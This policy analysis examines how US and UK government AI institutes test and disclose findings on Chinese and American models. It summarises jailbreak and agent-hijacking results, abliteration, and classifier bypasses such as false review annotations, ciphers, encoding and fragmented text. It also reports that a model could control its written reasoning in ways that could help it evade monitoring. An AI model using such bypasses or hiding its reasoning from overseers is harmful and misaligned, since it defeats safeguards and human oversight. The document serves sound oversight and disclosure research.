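A determined attacker would not stop at published tricks, so CAISI also ran an automated system that keeps inventing new attacks and adapting them to the model. GLM-5.2 held out for more attempts than the other open models but fewer than the closed American ones. This second test gave the attacker a single task, with five runs, so it is only weak evidence for the ranking. CAISI is suitably cautious, saying only that GLM-5.2 "appears potentially more robust" than other Chinese open models.

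GLM-5.2 also refused most of 30 plainly malicious requests about hacking. CAISI tried 30 public jailbreaks and picked the most effective one for each model. The jailbreaks often made GLM-5.2's answers less detailed. In the 2025 evaluation, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, a much higher rate, though the two sets of questions differ.

But GLM-5.2 never refused any of CAISI's ten tasks that required building a working exploit, a program that takes advantage of a software flaw, in up to 300 steps. Those tasks don't state a criminal purpose. The model's refusals apparently depended more on how a request was phrased than on the work requested, and an attacker can leave out the motive. Refusing all such requests would also block legitimate security researchers, who do the same work. On sensitive biology questions, GLM-5.2 answered less often than other Chinese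 models and much more often than American ones. CAISI scored whether the model answered and in how much detail, but not whether the answers were right.

All these figures are a lower bound on misuse, because anyone with the weights can remove the refusals. One way is abliteration, a technique that finds and removes the part of the network's internal activity that produces them.

### Testing without consent

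CAISI did not need Z.ai's help to evaluate GLM-5.2. It downloaded the model from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, and ran it on rented cloud servers, as it did with DeepSeek's models. Neither developer could refuse the evaluation, ask for changes or learn in advance what the report would say.

A tester working alone can easily underrate a model by setting it up badly, so CAISI took several precautions. It used the settings that Z.ai recommends and the same compressed version of the weights that Z.ai seems to serve to its customers. It reran two of the benchmarks on which Z.ai had published scores and got matching results. In the mathematics tests it used a special prompt from Z.ai, without which the scores CAISI measured were 5 to 10% lower. These choices favoured the Chinese model, and a hostile tester would probably not have used the special prompt.

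CAISI tested downloaded weights and did not query the services that Z.ai and DeepSeek run. It warns that those services might behave differently, especially in tests of security and safeguards. Its results therefore apply more directly to a model that a company installs on its own machines than to the one on Z.ai's website.

CAISI accessed the American models through their companies' online services. For the capability tests, it used versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview with the system-level safeguards switched off, so that filters would not interrupt a hacking exercise and understate the model's ability. The models still had their refusal training. For the hijacking and safeguard tests, CAISI switched the filters back on for GPT-5.5 and the Opus models, to match what the public gets, and added none to the Chinese models.

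The comparison of safeguards is still between American models with filters and Chinese models without them, which was the main complaint about the 2025 report, but CAISI now states this difference openly. Getting versions of the American models with their filters off required the developers' cooperation, whereas CAISI could download the Chinese models.

### American scores as a yardstick

A side effect of all this comparing is that CAISI has published quite a lot of numbers about named American models. The GLM-5.2 report includes these (percentages, rounded):

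| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (building exploits) | 21 | 57 | 38 | 41 |
| CTF-Archive (hacking exercises) | 39 | 66 | 48 | 71 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs) | 42 | 80 | 61 | 78 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 75 | 90 | 87 | 81 |
| FrontierScience (olympiad problems) | 75 | 83 | 80 | 79 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 91 | 93 | 91 | 96 |

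The scores for Mythos Preview, which CAISI published in an appendix to a report on a Chinese company, are the most striking because few people could have measured them. Anthropic had given the model only to selected defenders of important software, on the grounds that it could build sophisticated exploits by itself.

These count as named findings because CAISI published them itself and tied them to identified models. CAISI therefore does publish findings about American models, but it uses them as a yardstick for Chinese ones. ExploitBench measures how well a model can turn a flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine into an exploit, and Mythos Preview scores nearly three times as high as GLM-5.2. CAISI presents this gap as how far a Chinese model trails, and draws no conclusion about what the American models' lead means for people who defend networks. None of the key findings concerns a weakness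 in an American model, although the safeguard tests covered GPT-5.5 and three versions of Opus.

### Kimi K3, tested before its weights were out

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and promised the weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI published a joint assessment of the model on 23 July (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). It covers only cyber capabilities, and the institutes describe it as preliminary.

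One of its two tests was ExploitBench, which Carnegie Mellon University developed. For each of 41 faults in Chrome's JavaScript engine, the model gets a version with the fault and the patch that repairs it, and has to build the most powerful exploit it can. Kimi K3 scored 32%, against 24% for GLM-5.2. The leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The gap was widest for the most powerful exploits, which let an attacker run any code on the target's machine. Kimi K3 built none of these, while the strongest models built them for 20 of the 41 faults on average.

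The other test was "The Last Ones", a simulated company network of about 20 machines in which an attack takes 32 steps. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Over ten attempts, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the most capable American models reached step 28.5.

Kimi K3 completed all 32 steps in one of its ten attempts, and the other nine averaged about 15. The best closed models did so in six or seven attempts out of ten. The single success may matter more to a defender than the average, because an attacker with a cheap model can keep trying. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone directs it to and gives it a way in. They added that the simulated network has no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms, and an attack route that its designers deliberately included.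 Kimi K3's safeguards never stopped it from attempting an attack.

The institutes do not explain in their report how they got access to Kimi K3. Moonshot had released the model a week earlier without its weights, so they couldn't have downloaded it from a public site. They say only that "the specifics of Kimi K3's hosting setup" led them to run a selective set of tests. The word "hosting" suggests that they used the model over the internet. They may have signed up as customers, though a private arrangement with Moonshot would also fit the evidence. A third company could hardly have hosted the model without the weights unless Moonshot agreed. Any of these routes would have left the institutes less independent than they were with GLM-5.2, because whoever runs a model can see what testers send to it, and can change or withdraw it.

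Because the assessment was limited, its overall cyber rating for Kimi K3 rests on ExploitBench alone and has a wider margin of error than the other models' ratings. However, the institutes issued their warning four days before the deadline for releasing the weights. Nobody could have recalled the model once the weights were released.

The joint assessment is also less specific about American models than the GLM-5.2 report from six days earlier, giving averages for "the most cyber-capable U.S. models" without naming them. Mythos Preview, the best American performer on ExploitBench in the GLM-5.2 report, scored 57%, well below the joint assessment's American average of 76.2%. GLM-5.2's own score rose only from 21% to 24% between the two reports, so a change in the test set-up probably explains little of the difference. The average more likely includes stronger American models than any in the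 earlier table.

### The British study of open and closed models

AISI published its own study, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), before the weights of Kimi K3 came out. The study is the source of the estimate of a four-to-seven-month gap between open and closed models, which AISI measured in two ways.

AISI first gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, ranging from exercises for a technically minded beginner to problems that require a specialist with ten years' experience. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both four months older, at every level of difficulty. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older. AISI then tested the models on The Last Ones, where GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. V4 Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was not a frontier model even when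 it was new.

AISI has fewer simulated networks than short tasks, so it gives the second result less weight. It also can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks the skill for the next step or because it loses track of a long operation.

Like CAISI before it, the British institute found that GLM-5.2's cyber abilities matched those of Opus 4.6. The two institutes used different tasks, so their agreement is some evidence that the finding is right. The British institute put V4 Pro five months behind and CAISI put it eight months behind, but CAISI's figure covers mathematics, science and programming as well as hacking.

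A full attempt at The Last Ones cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro, at the developers' list prices. For the price of one attempt with Opus, an attacker could make about 70 with V4 Pro, though each would be much less likely to get far. V4 Pro also refused a few of the short tasks, and AISI got round the refusals by asking again.

A lag measured in months can mislead when progress is uneven. In April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made two of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had seen since it began testing in 2023. In June, GLM-5.2 equalled a February model, so it was four months behind, but the frontier had moved a long way since February. AISI warns that its result does not predict whether open models will repeat those jumps as quickly.

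The two institutes also group the same models differently. CAISI draws one line for the United States and one for China, showing which country is ahead. AISI instead compares open and closed models, which tells readers what is coming and roughly when. It does not mention China, although both of the open models it tested are Chinese. It begins with the benefits of open weights, such as privacy and independence from a supplier, before calling the release of a dangerous model a "persistent and irreversible risk".

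### GLM-5.3

GLM-5.3 soon became a test case for the British warning. Z.ai announced the model on 14 August and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company wanted the time to test and strengthen its safety controls. CAISI published its assessment on 17 September, about three weeks after the weights came out, and ranked GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

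Groups outside CAISI reached the same ranking. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts GLM-5.3 first among open models on an index from the research group Epoch AI. The security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result the firm had recorded for an openly available model. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) adds that in separate tests the model repeatedly ignored instructions.

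Anthropic published a harsher analysis twelve days after CAISI's. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that simple techniques bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. They wrote that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, has strong abilities to build complete exploits by itself, but that it lacks meaningful protection against misuse.

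Anthropic sells a rival product, and its argument for releasing Mythos Preview to only a few trusted users looks stronger the more dangerous GLM-5.3 appears. Its assessment is also in some tension with Epoch's estimate. Six to seven months before August is January or February, and Mythos Preview dates from April, so GLM-5.3 had not caught up with it on Epoch's index. But the finding about safeguards fits CAISI's measurements of GLM-5.2, which never refused to build an exploit, and Z.ai's two weeks of extra work do not seem to have changed much.

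### A cooler tone, and no more censorship tests

The 2026 reports are more measured than the 2025 report on DeepSeek. NIST announced the DeepSeek evaluation under a headline about "Shortcomings and Risks" and included Lutnick's warning about foreign AI. The pages on V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 have neutral titles and do not quote politicians. CAISI says "probably" where it is unsure, and its key findings include strengths of the Chinese models, such as V4 Pro's low cost and GLM-5.2's resistance to hijacking.

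Some of the change must come from the models. GLM-5.2 withstood published attacks and refused most openly malicious requests, so an accurate report on it had to be milder than one on R1-0528. That can't be the whole explanation, because CAISI could have written a frightening press release about a free model that builds exploits on request, but instead wrote a short list of findings. CAISI still publishes unflattering results. The joint assessment of Kimi K3 uses "significantly below" three times in its opening summary.

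The subjects of CAISI's assessments changed more than their manner. None of the reports on V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 contains a test for party propaganda, and the GLM-5.3 assessment is about cyber capabilities. Censorship was the only subject on which the Action Plan had expressly told CAISI to publish evaluations of Chinese models, "as appropriate". CAISI may have continued the test privately, or dropped it when Mythos Preview made hacking a more urgent concern. Of CAISI's written instructions, the one on censorship best explains the 2025 DeepSeek report, but it explains rather little of what CAISI published about Chinese models in 2026. Those publications better match its standing task of comparing American and adversary systems, though that task does not mention publication.

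## Findings on American models that the companies announced

Since the US AI Safety Institute became CAISI in June 2025, every model evaluation on NIST's list of the centre's publications has been of a Chinese model. CAISI still tests American models, but apart from the scores it publishes for comparison with Chinese ones, the public has learned its findings mostly from the companies. Detailed findings by Britain's AISI on OpenAI's and Anthropic's safeguards also came out through the companies in 2025, though in 2026 AISI published critical reports of its own as well. In 2024, the two institutes had published their findings on American models themselves.

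### The joint reports of 2024

On 19 November 2024, four weeks after Anthropic released an upgraded version of its model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the two institutes published a joint evaluation of it. They had tested the model for a limited period before the release and given Anthropic their findings in advance. The summary, NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, covers biology, hacking, software development and safeguards. The technical report behind it, by US AISI and UK AISI (2024), runs to more than 40 pages and sets out the methods and margins of error. (US AISI was the American institute's abbreviation at the time.)

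Anthropic's safeguards did badly in the tests. AISI tried a jailbreak it had developed against the previous version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the upgraded one. The model complied with 78% of harmful requests about crime, hacking, and chemical and biological weapons at the first attempt, and 98% within five attempts. The jailbreak barely affected the model's accuracy on graduate-level science questions, which was 60.6% without it and 60.1% with it. AISI also used a simple template to attack agents built on the model, which raised their compliance with malicious tasks from 13% to 84%.

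The American team had another language model grade answers for helpfulness from 1 to 5. Without a jailbreak, 98% of the answers to harmful requests scored 1, meaning useless to the person asking. With any of four jailbreaks, at least half scored 4 or 5, the grades for comprehensive and detailed instructions. Because a model did the grading, the scores are a rough guide to how dangerous the answers were.

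AISI's figures are in the same range as the 94% compliance that CAISI reported for DeepSeek's R1-0528 ten months later. The two models can't be ranked on these figures because the requests and jailbreaks differed. But AISI's figures do show that both governments were once willing to publish a damaging result about a leading American model.

The technical report also compared the upgraded model's safeguards with those of the older version. Anthropic had apparently strengthened the model against some attacks and weakened it against others. The same jailbreak worked at the first attempt 99% of the time on the older version and 78% on the upgraded one, although some of the drop may have come from AISI having tuned it on the older version. A second jailbreak worked better on the upgraded model, with a first-attempt success rate of 36%, up from 25%. A third succeeded within 20 attempts on 19% of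 requests, down from 53%.

The institutes presented these findings mildly. The summary reports that the American team got round the safeguards "in most cases" and that AISI could do so routinely. After each finding, it adds that earlier research had found the same weakness in other AI systems. The technical report warns readers not to treat the results as showing whether the model was safe to release. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, wrote more bluntly that the results showed "significant shortcomings that raise alarming questions about the state of AI safety".

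The joint evaluation was also incomplete. AISI withheld its biology results without giving a reason, and both institutes concealed which jailbreaks they had used. The American team published its biology results. The model scored well below human experts on most types of question, but with software tools it beat them at interpreting DNA and protein sequences.

OpenAI released its o1 model on 5 December 2024, along with the *o1 System Card* (2024), which describes the model's risks and the tests done on it. In its one sentence on the government testing, the card states that both institutes had evaluated a version of o1 and that the results were "not included in this report". The institutes published the results 13 days later in NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*.

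The o1 evaluation is much less critical, mainly because it has no section on safeguards, which the institutes did not explain. They found o1 largely on par with the models they compared it with, except that it solved three cryptography exercises that none of them had. The version they tested had trouble using tools and formatting its output. They worked around these faults but warned that a better-tuned version might score higher.

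The main scores in the two summaries were as follows (percentages; "best rival" is the highest-scoring comparison model):

| Test | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Best rival | o1 | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 public hacking exercises (US) | 32.5 | 35 | 45 | 35 |
| Apprentice-level hacking tasks (UK) | 36 | 29 | 36 | 46 |
| Improving machine-learning models (US) | 57 | 48 | 48 | 49 |
| Software engineering (UK) | 66 | 64 | 50 | 67 |
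| General reasoning (UK) | 47 | 35 | 57 | 58 |

Some of these gaps are tiny. On the American hacking test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved one fewer exercise than its best rival. Scores from the two evaluations also can't be compared with each other. The upgraded Sonnet averaged 57% at improving machine-learning models in November, but in December the best of the models compared with o1 reached only 49%, even though Sonnet was one of those models. The institutes must have changed the set-up or left Sonnet out of that test.

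Even so, both evaluations do well on most of this report's measures of candour. The institutes published them under their own names within a month of the models' release, identified the models, and gave figures and methods. Only the Claude evaluation reports a serious weakness.

### ChatGPT Agent and Claude's classifiers

On 12 September 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each published a post about their work with the two institutes. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the more alarming case. In July OpenAI had released ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks on a computer for its user. CAISI had early access to it and then attacked the released version.

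CAISI used ChatGPT Agent to help find two previously unknown security flaws in the product. Under certain conditions, an attacker could use them to take remote control of the computer systems the agent could reach during a session, and to impersonate the user on other websites where they were logged in. At first CAISI thought nobody could exploit the flaws, because other parts of the product's design blocked such attacks. It then got past those defences by combining the flaws with agent hijacking, and the complete attack worked about half the time.

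CAISI reported the attack immediately, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. OpenAI's post doesn't give the date of the report, so readers can't tell how long users of the released product were exposed. It also doesn't state how many attempts the 50% figure is based on, or whether OpenAI checked if anyone else had used the flaws.

AISI's work with OpenAI was about biological weapons. From May, AISI tried to find universal jailbreaks for ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. A universal jailbreak is a single method that defeats a model's safeguards across many different requests. OpenAI gave AISI prototypes of the safeguards, versions of the models with some protections removed, and the internal reasoning of the models that monitor conversations for danger. OpenAI also switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts. The teams met about once a week. AISI attacked the safeguards, OpenAI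 strengthened them, and AISI attacked again.

AISI submitted more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. The vulnerabilities included settings that let malicious content into or out of the product without triggering moderation. Some reports led to engineering fixes, some to changes in how OpenAI enforced its policies, and some to further training of the filters. The post doesn't say how many universal jailbreaks there were, how often they worked, or whether OpenAI fixed everything. In an article on the ChatGPT Agent system card, VentureBeat reported that outside testers had exposed seven universal exploits. It also described AISI's access to the agent's internal reasoning as unprecedented.

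OpenAI also reported that AISI thought the safeguards had become substantially stronger. By the end, finding a universal jailbreak took sophisticated techniques and set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have noticed and banned a real attacker. That may well be right, but OpenAI is the only source readers have for AISI's opinion.

Anthropic's post describes the weaknesses in more detail than OpenAI's account of AISI's work, but contains no figures at all. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) concerns its Constitutional Classifiers, filters that watch for jailbreaks, which the institutes tested on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. It lists five kinds of weakness:

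- False annotations, such as a claim that a human had already reviewed the material, got requests past the classifiers entirely.
- A universal jailbreak encoded harmful conversations in a form that the classifiers missed.
- Ciphers and swapped characters disguised harmful requests.
- Harmful text broken into innocent-looking fragments, inside a longer passage, also got through.
- An automated system improved a weak jailbreak step by step until it had an effective universal one.

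Anthropic wrote that it had patched the weaknesses in the first group. It restructured its safeguards in response to the encoded jailbreak, which means that a simple patch would not have been enough. When it published the post, it was still using the last jailbreak to improve its safeguards, and it did not claim to have fixed the problem. It did not give a success rate or repair time for any of the five, or say which institute had found each one.

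In 2025, readers knew less about how well Claude's safeguards worked than they had in 2024. They could compare how two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet held up under the same jailbreak, but they couldn't do the same for Opus 4 and 4.1. The safeguards may have improved a great deal, but outsiders couldn't check this from Anthropic's list.

In its post, OpenAI was frank about its own product, admitting that attackers could take over a user's agent half the time. But each company chose which flaws to describe, and mostly described ones it had fixed or was fixing. Neither gave a full count of what the institutes had found or listed the weaknesses that remained.

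Neither institute's page on the work fills these gaps. In *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, UK AISI welcomes the posts and refers readers to the companies' websites for details. It says the work is meant to inform governments about AI's risks and help developers make their systems more secure. CAISI followed on 25 September with *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (NIST, 2025). It says it identified security issues but describes none of them, and it links to the same two posts.

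Five days later CAISI published its evaluation of DeepSeek on NIST's website, with exact figures for hijacking agents built on DeepSeek's models. CAISI had also hijacked an American agent, but that week readers could learn this only from OpenAI.

There were some good reasons for treating the two cases differently. Experts with early access had built the attack on ChatGPT Agent for that one product, whereas CAISI had tested DeepSeek's models in simulations that it could repeat on other models. OpenAI could also fix its product for every user at once, but DeepSeek can't fix copies of a model that people have already downloaded. The main reason to report flaws privately is to give the developer time to make such fixes. By 25 September, though, OpenAI had fixed the flaws and described them publicly, so a CAISI account would have given attackers little help.

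### Government testing in system cards

Developers also mention government testing in the system cards they publish with new models. These passages vary widely in detail. The o1 card's passage is a single sentence and among the least informative.

OpenAI published the most informative findings in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), released with the model on 3 September. One section reports AISI's tests of how easily people could monitor Astra by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. Developers search this text for signs of misbehavior, so a model that can reason without writing, or control what it writes, is harder to supervise.

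AISI found that Astra was much better than OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol at solving mathematics problems without writing any reasoning and at controlling its written reasoning. It measured the first ability by the difficulty of the problems a model can solve half the time, expressed as a length of time. Astra reached 30.9 minutes and GPT-5.6 Sol 3.6. When AISI told the models to follow a rule in their written reasoning, Astra obeyed in 93% of cases and GPT-5.6 Sol in 48%. On long simulated cyberattacks, up to 80% of the summaries of Astra's reasoning that customers normally receive were missing, so anyone relying on them could have little to monitor.

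AISI concluded that Astra had capabilities that could help the model evade monitoring. It had not tested whether Astra actually did so, and it had been unable to complete its tests of Astra working as an agent. The card includes these limits and AISI's remark that the short testing time had restricted the depth of its analysis. AISI probably supplied or approved the wording, because the passage is careful about what AISI does and does not claim, but OpenAI doesn't explain how it was written.

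This critical finding about a named American model included figures and came out on the day the model was released. The 2024 joint evaluations took longer to come out. But OpenAI's own tests had also found Astra harder to monitor than its predecessor, and the company said so at the top of the card, so printing AISI's results did the company little harm. The passage doesn't show what OpenAI would do with a government finding it disputed.

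According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (9 June 2026) both list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none that CAISI found. Nine months before Anthropic's card, CAISI had found the most serious flaw described in either company's post.

Transformer takes this as a sign that AISI is better at finding weaknesses, and notes that AISI has more than three times as many staff as CAISI. That is plausible, but a system card includes only what the company chose to publish. CAISI may have spent its time measuring what the models could do, or reported flaws that the companies left out. It may also have passed its findings to other parts of the government in secret.

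The British contributions also depend on access. Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, relayed a Financial Times report that Anthropic had declined to let AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release. Two weeks later Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, described reports that AISI would not be able to test new models from either company. A developer that withholds a model until release has no British findings to put in the system card, whatever its reason for withholding the model.

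### What the testing agreements reveal about publication

CAISI's access to American models began with two memoranda of understanding, which the US AI Safety Institute announced on 29 August 2024. Under the terms described in NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, OpenAI and Anthropic would give the institute access to major new models before and after release, and would work with it on research into measuring and reducing risks. The institute also planned to suggest safety improvements to the companies, working closely with its British counterpart. Jackson's *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (2024) describes the memoranda as not legally binding.

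CAISI has since renegotiated its earlier agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026, and added that the earlier partnerships now reflected the Commerce Secretary's directives and the AI Action Plan. A spokesperson confirmed to Axios that the work with OpenAI and Anthropic was "ongoing" under "updated MOUs" (*U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*). Neither the announcement nor the spokesperson gave the date of the renegotiation or the clauses that changed.

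The May announcement describes how the testing works. CAISI may test models before release and assess them again afterwards, and developers often supply versions with their safeguards reduced or removed. Evaluators from other parts of the government may take part and give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, an interagency group on AI and national security that CAISI convenes. The agreements also support testing in classified environments, which goes beyond the unclassified tests in CAISI's 2025 task list. Secrecy law may therefore keep some results from the public even if the company wants to publish them.

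The 2024 and 2026 announcements don't specify who controls publication, or whether a company may see a report in advance, ask for changes, delay it or veto it. They also don't specify how long CAISI must keep a developer's information confidential, or what happens to the results if the developer never releases the model. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*, an independent record of the May agreements, lists the same terms as their announcement and doesn't mention publication either.

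Less than three months after signing its memorandum, the American institute published the evaluation in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet's safeguards did badly, so either the original terms allowed publication or Anthropic agreed to it. If a contract now prevents CAISI from publishing such results, the restriction was probably added in the renegotiation. The government may instead have chosen not to publish. The June 2026 order to stop publishing reviews of American models fits this second explanation better, because the order would have had little purpose if the companies could already block the reviews.

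The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026. The following month, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the White House had not released the text.

### More than 40 evaluations and a deleted web page

In the May announcement, CAISI also said it had completed "more than 40 such evaluations", some of them on leading models that were still unreleased. "Such" refers to evaluations under the agreements with developers, so the figure probably doesn't include CAISI's work on Chinese models.

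Only two full evaluations are public, the joint reports on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, both from before the renaming. They equal at most 5% of those 40 or more evaluations. Adding the three reports on Chinese models that CAISI had published by then would bring the total to five, or at most 12.5%.

CAISI's figure of 40 probably covers fewer than 40 different models. Anthropic gave the institutes several versions of the same classifiers, and CAISI may count each round of testing separately. It hasn't published a list or said whether the figure goes back to 2024. Some of the work could be too minor or too sensitive for a public report. Even together, these possibilities seem unlikely to explain why CAISI has published no evaluation of an American model since June 2025.

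In mid-2026 the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and the models went offline as a result. According to Transformer, CAISI seems to have tested them only days earlier, and its director, Chris Fall, reportedly received a briefing on what they could do. Transformer concluded that these evaluations had little influence on the decision. CAISI hasn't published its results, so outsiders can't judge whether they supported the controls.

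Rozen (2026), in *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*, reported for Reuters that by 11 May, six days after the May announcement was published, its link led to an error message. The link later redirected to CAISI's home page. Neither the Commerce Department nor the White House immediately responded to Reuters.

Two days later an anonymous source told Axios that officials had told CAISI's staff, without explanation, to take the page down. The White House and the Commerce Department declined to comment on the record about the reason or about whether the testing programme was continuing, according to Axios' *AI executive action stalled by infighting* (2026). The page's removal is not in doubt, but only that source supports the claim that officials ordered it.

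The administration was then arguing about whether the testing of advanced models should stay in the Commerce Department or move to the national security agencies. According to The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself*, the Office of the National Cyber Director had proposed a large evaluation centre under the Director of National Intelligence, and Commerce officials were resisting. A page advertising CAISI's new agreements would have been awkward during that dispute. This is a reasonable guess at the motive, though nobody in the government has confirmed it.

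Others in the president's circle doubted that American models were the main problem. David Sacks, the former White House AI and crypto czar, told Fox Business that week that "the real issue is not what the American labs do". He was more worried that Chinese and other models would have advanced hacking abilities within about six months.

CAISI seems to have continued the testing after the deletion, since two sources told Transformer that it was carrying on as before. But as of early December, NIST's list of the centre's publications still does not include the May agreements.

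## Private repair or public disclosure as the purpose of testing

Whether CAISI's silence about American models is a failure depends on what government testing is for. On one view, an institute should report flaws privately so the developer can repair them, because publication could help attackers or discourage companies from cooperating. On the other view, a government tests models to inform the public, including buyers and legislators, who can't judge a product from repairs they never hear about. Software security has a compromise called coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which the finder reports a flaw privately, gives the company a fixed time to repair it, and then publishes it.

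### The case for confidential testing

In September 2025 NIST wrote that CAISI had assembled its scientists "to protect American AI innovations". A body with that job succeeds whenever a flaw is fixed, even if the flaw is never made public. UK AISI described its safeguards work that month and named governments and developers as the beneficiaries, but not the public.

The best practical argument for discretion is that companies give testers material they would be reckless to share with someone who might publish it. Anthropic gave the government testers the design of its safeguards, a record of vulnerabilities it already knew about, and its detailed rules on which requests to block. The testers could also see the scores its classifiers gave each attack, which showed how close the attack had come to working.

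OpenAI also raises a point about fairness, since AISI had tools and information that real attackers lack and so found some failures that attackers would have struggled to reach. Publishing only the success rate from such a test could make a product look more dangerous than it is, although AISI could address that by explaining how it ran the test.

Early access also matters because, as Ticong points out, a tester who first sees a model after its release has missed the period when the developer could still change the safeguards before launch. If an institute lost that access by publishing frankly, the public might get more information but worse products. Neither company says in its post that publication would have this effect; it is an inference from how much the companies have to lose.

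A company that shares flaws with a government risks restrictions on its models as well as bad publicity. *Coleman's AI Policy Update (August 3–7, 2026)* (Coleman, 2026) says the export controls that took Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models offline in June 2026 were reportedly triggered when Amazon told officials how a user could bypass the safeguards. A promise not to publish would therefore remove only some of the risk of cooperating.

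### The case for telling the public

Governments also argue for public disclosure. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) gives greater transparency and public understanding as reasons for publishing an overview of two years of tests. It also describes the institute sharing findings with companies through day-to-day contact, so the British government evidently thinks one institute can do both.

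The Commerce Department justified publishing the DeepSeek evaluation by citing the public's need to know. NIST warned that the models' shortcomings might put application developers and consumers at risk, and both groups can respond by choosing another product. A business that builds an agent on an American model has the same interest in knowing how easily attackers can hijack that agent.

Much of the recent criticism from outside government concerns the White House's secret framework for testing models, and it comes from people who want more regulation as well as people who want less. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a non-profit that wants enforceable federal rules, called the framework a rulebook for protecting the public and objected that only technology companies could read it. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) also quotes Adam Thierer of the R Street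 Institute, who expected a closed process to be more "arbitrary and burdensome" than the Biden administration's approach.

Mingyan Liu makes a more technical case in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). The director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard for which models the framework covers and decides which models meet it. Nobody outside is assigned to catch mistakes, which Liu thinks weakens the framework's credibility. Liu proposes that federally funded research centres with security clearance check the assessments, and that NIST publish the criteria for choosing the "trusted partners" who get models early. Liu doesn't ask for the results to be published, so these changes would make the testing more reliable without telling buyers anything about a particular model.

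Semafor compared the framework with drug approval and car safety, where people would have little confidence in secret tests, but concluded that the science of testing AI is too young for the government to have much to hide. That seems to favor openness, because outsiders are more likely to find mistakes in a young science if they can read the methods.

Repaired flaws are worth knowing about too. Suppose one company fixed 12 serious jailbreaks within a day each, and a rival took six months to fix two. A buyer would want to know that, as would a legislator deciding whether voluntary testing works. If both companies made all their repairs in private, their products would look the same.

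### A jailbreak on a 90-day clock

The best-known version of coordinated disclosure comes from Project Zero, a Google team that looks for unknown flaws in widely used software. The team tells each vendor that it will publish its report after 90 days (Google Project Zero, 2019). If the vendor releases a fix before then, Project Zero publishes 30 days after the fix, so that users have time to install it. If there is no fix, it publishes at the deadline, which gives the vendor a reason to hurry.

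In July 2025 Google Project Zero began a trial of publicly announcing that it had found a flaw within about a week of reporting it to the vendor. Willis (2025) explained that a supplier often has a fix ready before the makers of products built on its software have adopted it. The announcement names the vendor, the product, the date of the report and the deadline, and Willis called it "an alert, not a blueprint for attackers". In *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2025) had "mixed feelings" about the change. The trial was still running in November 2026, when Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* listed flaws reported to Apple on 30 October with a deadline of 28 January.

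AISI could apply the same rules to a jailbreak. Imagine that its testers find one in a company's chatbot:

1. On 1 March they discover a prompt that gets the chatbot to answer 70 out of 100 dangerous chemistry questions. They repeat the test and record the version of the model and its settings.
2. On 2 March they send the company the prompt and the results, with notice that AISI will publish on 31 May, 90 days later.
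3. By 9 March AISI's website shows the company, the product, the date of the report and the deadline.
4. On 20 April the company updates its filters. The testers try the prompt again, and it gets no answers.
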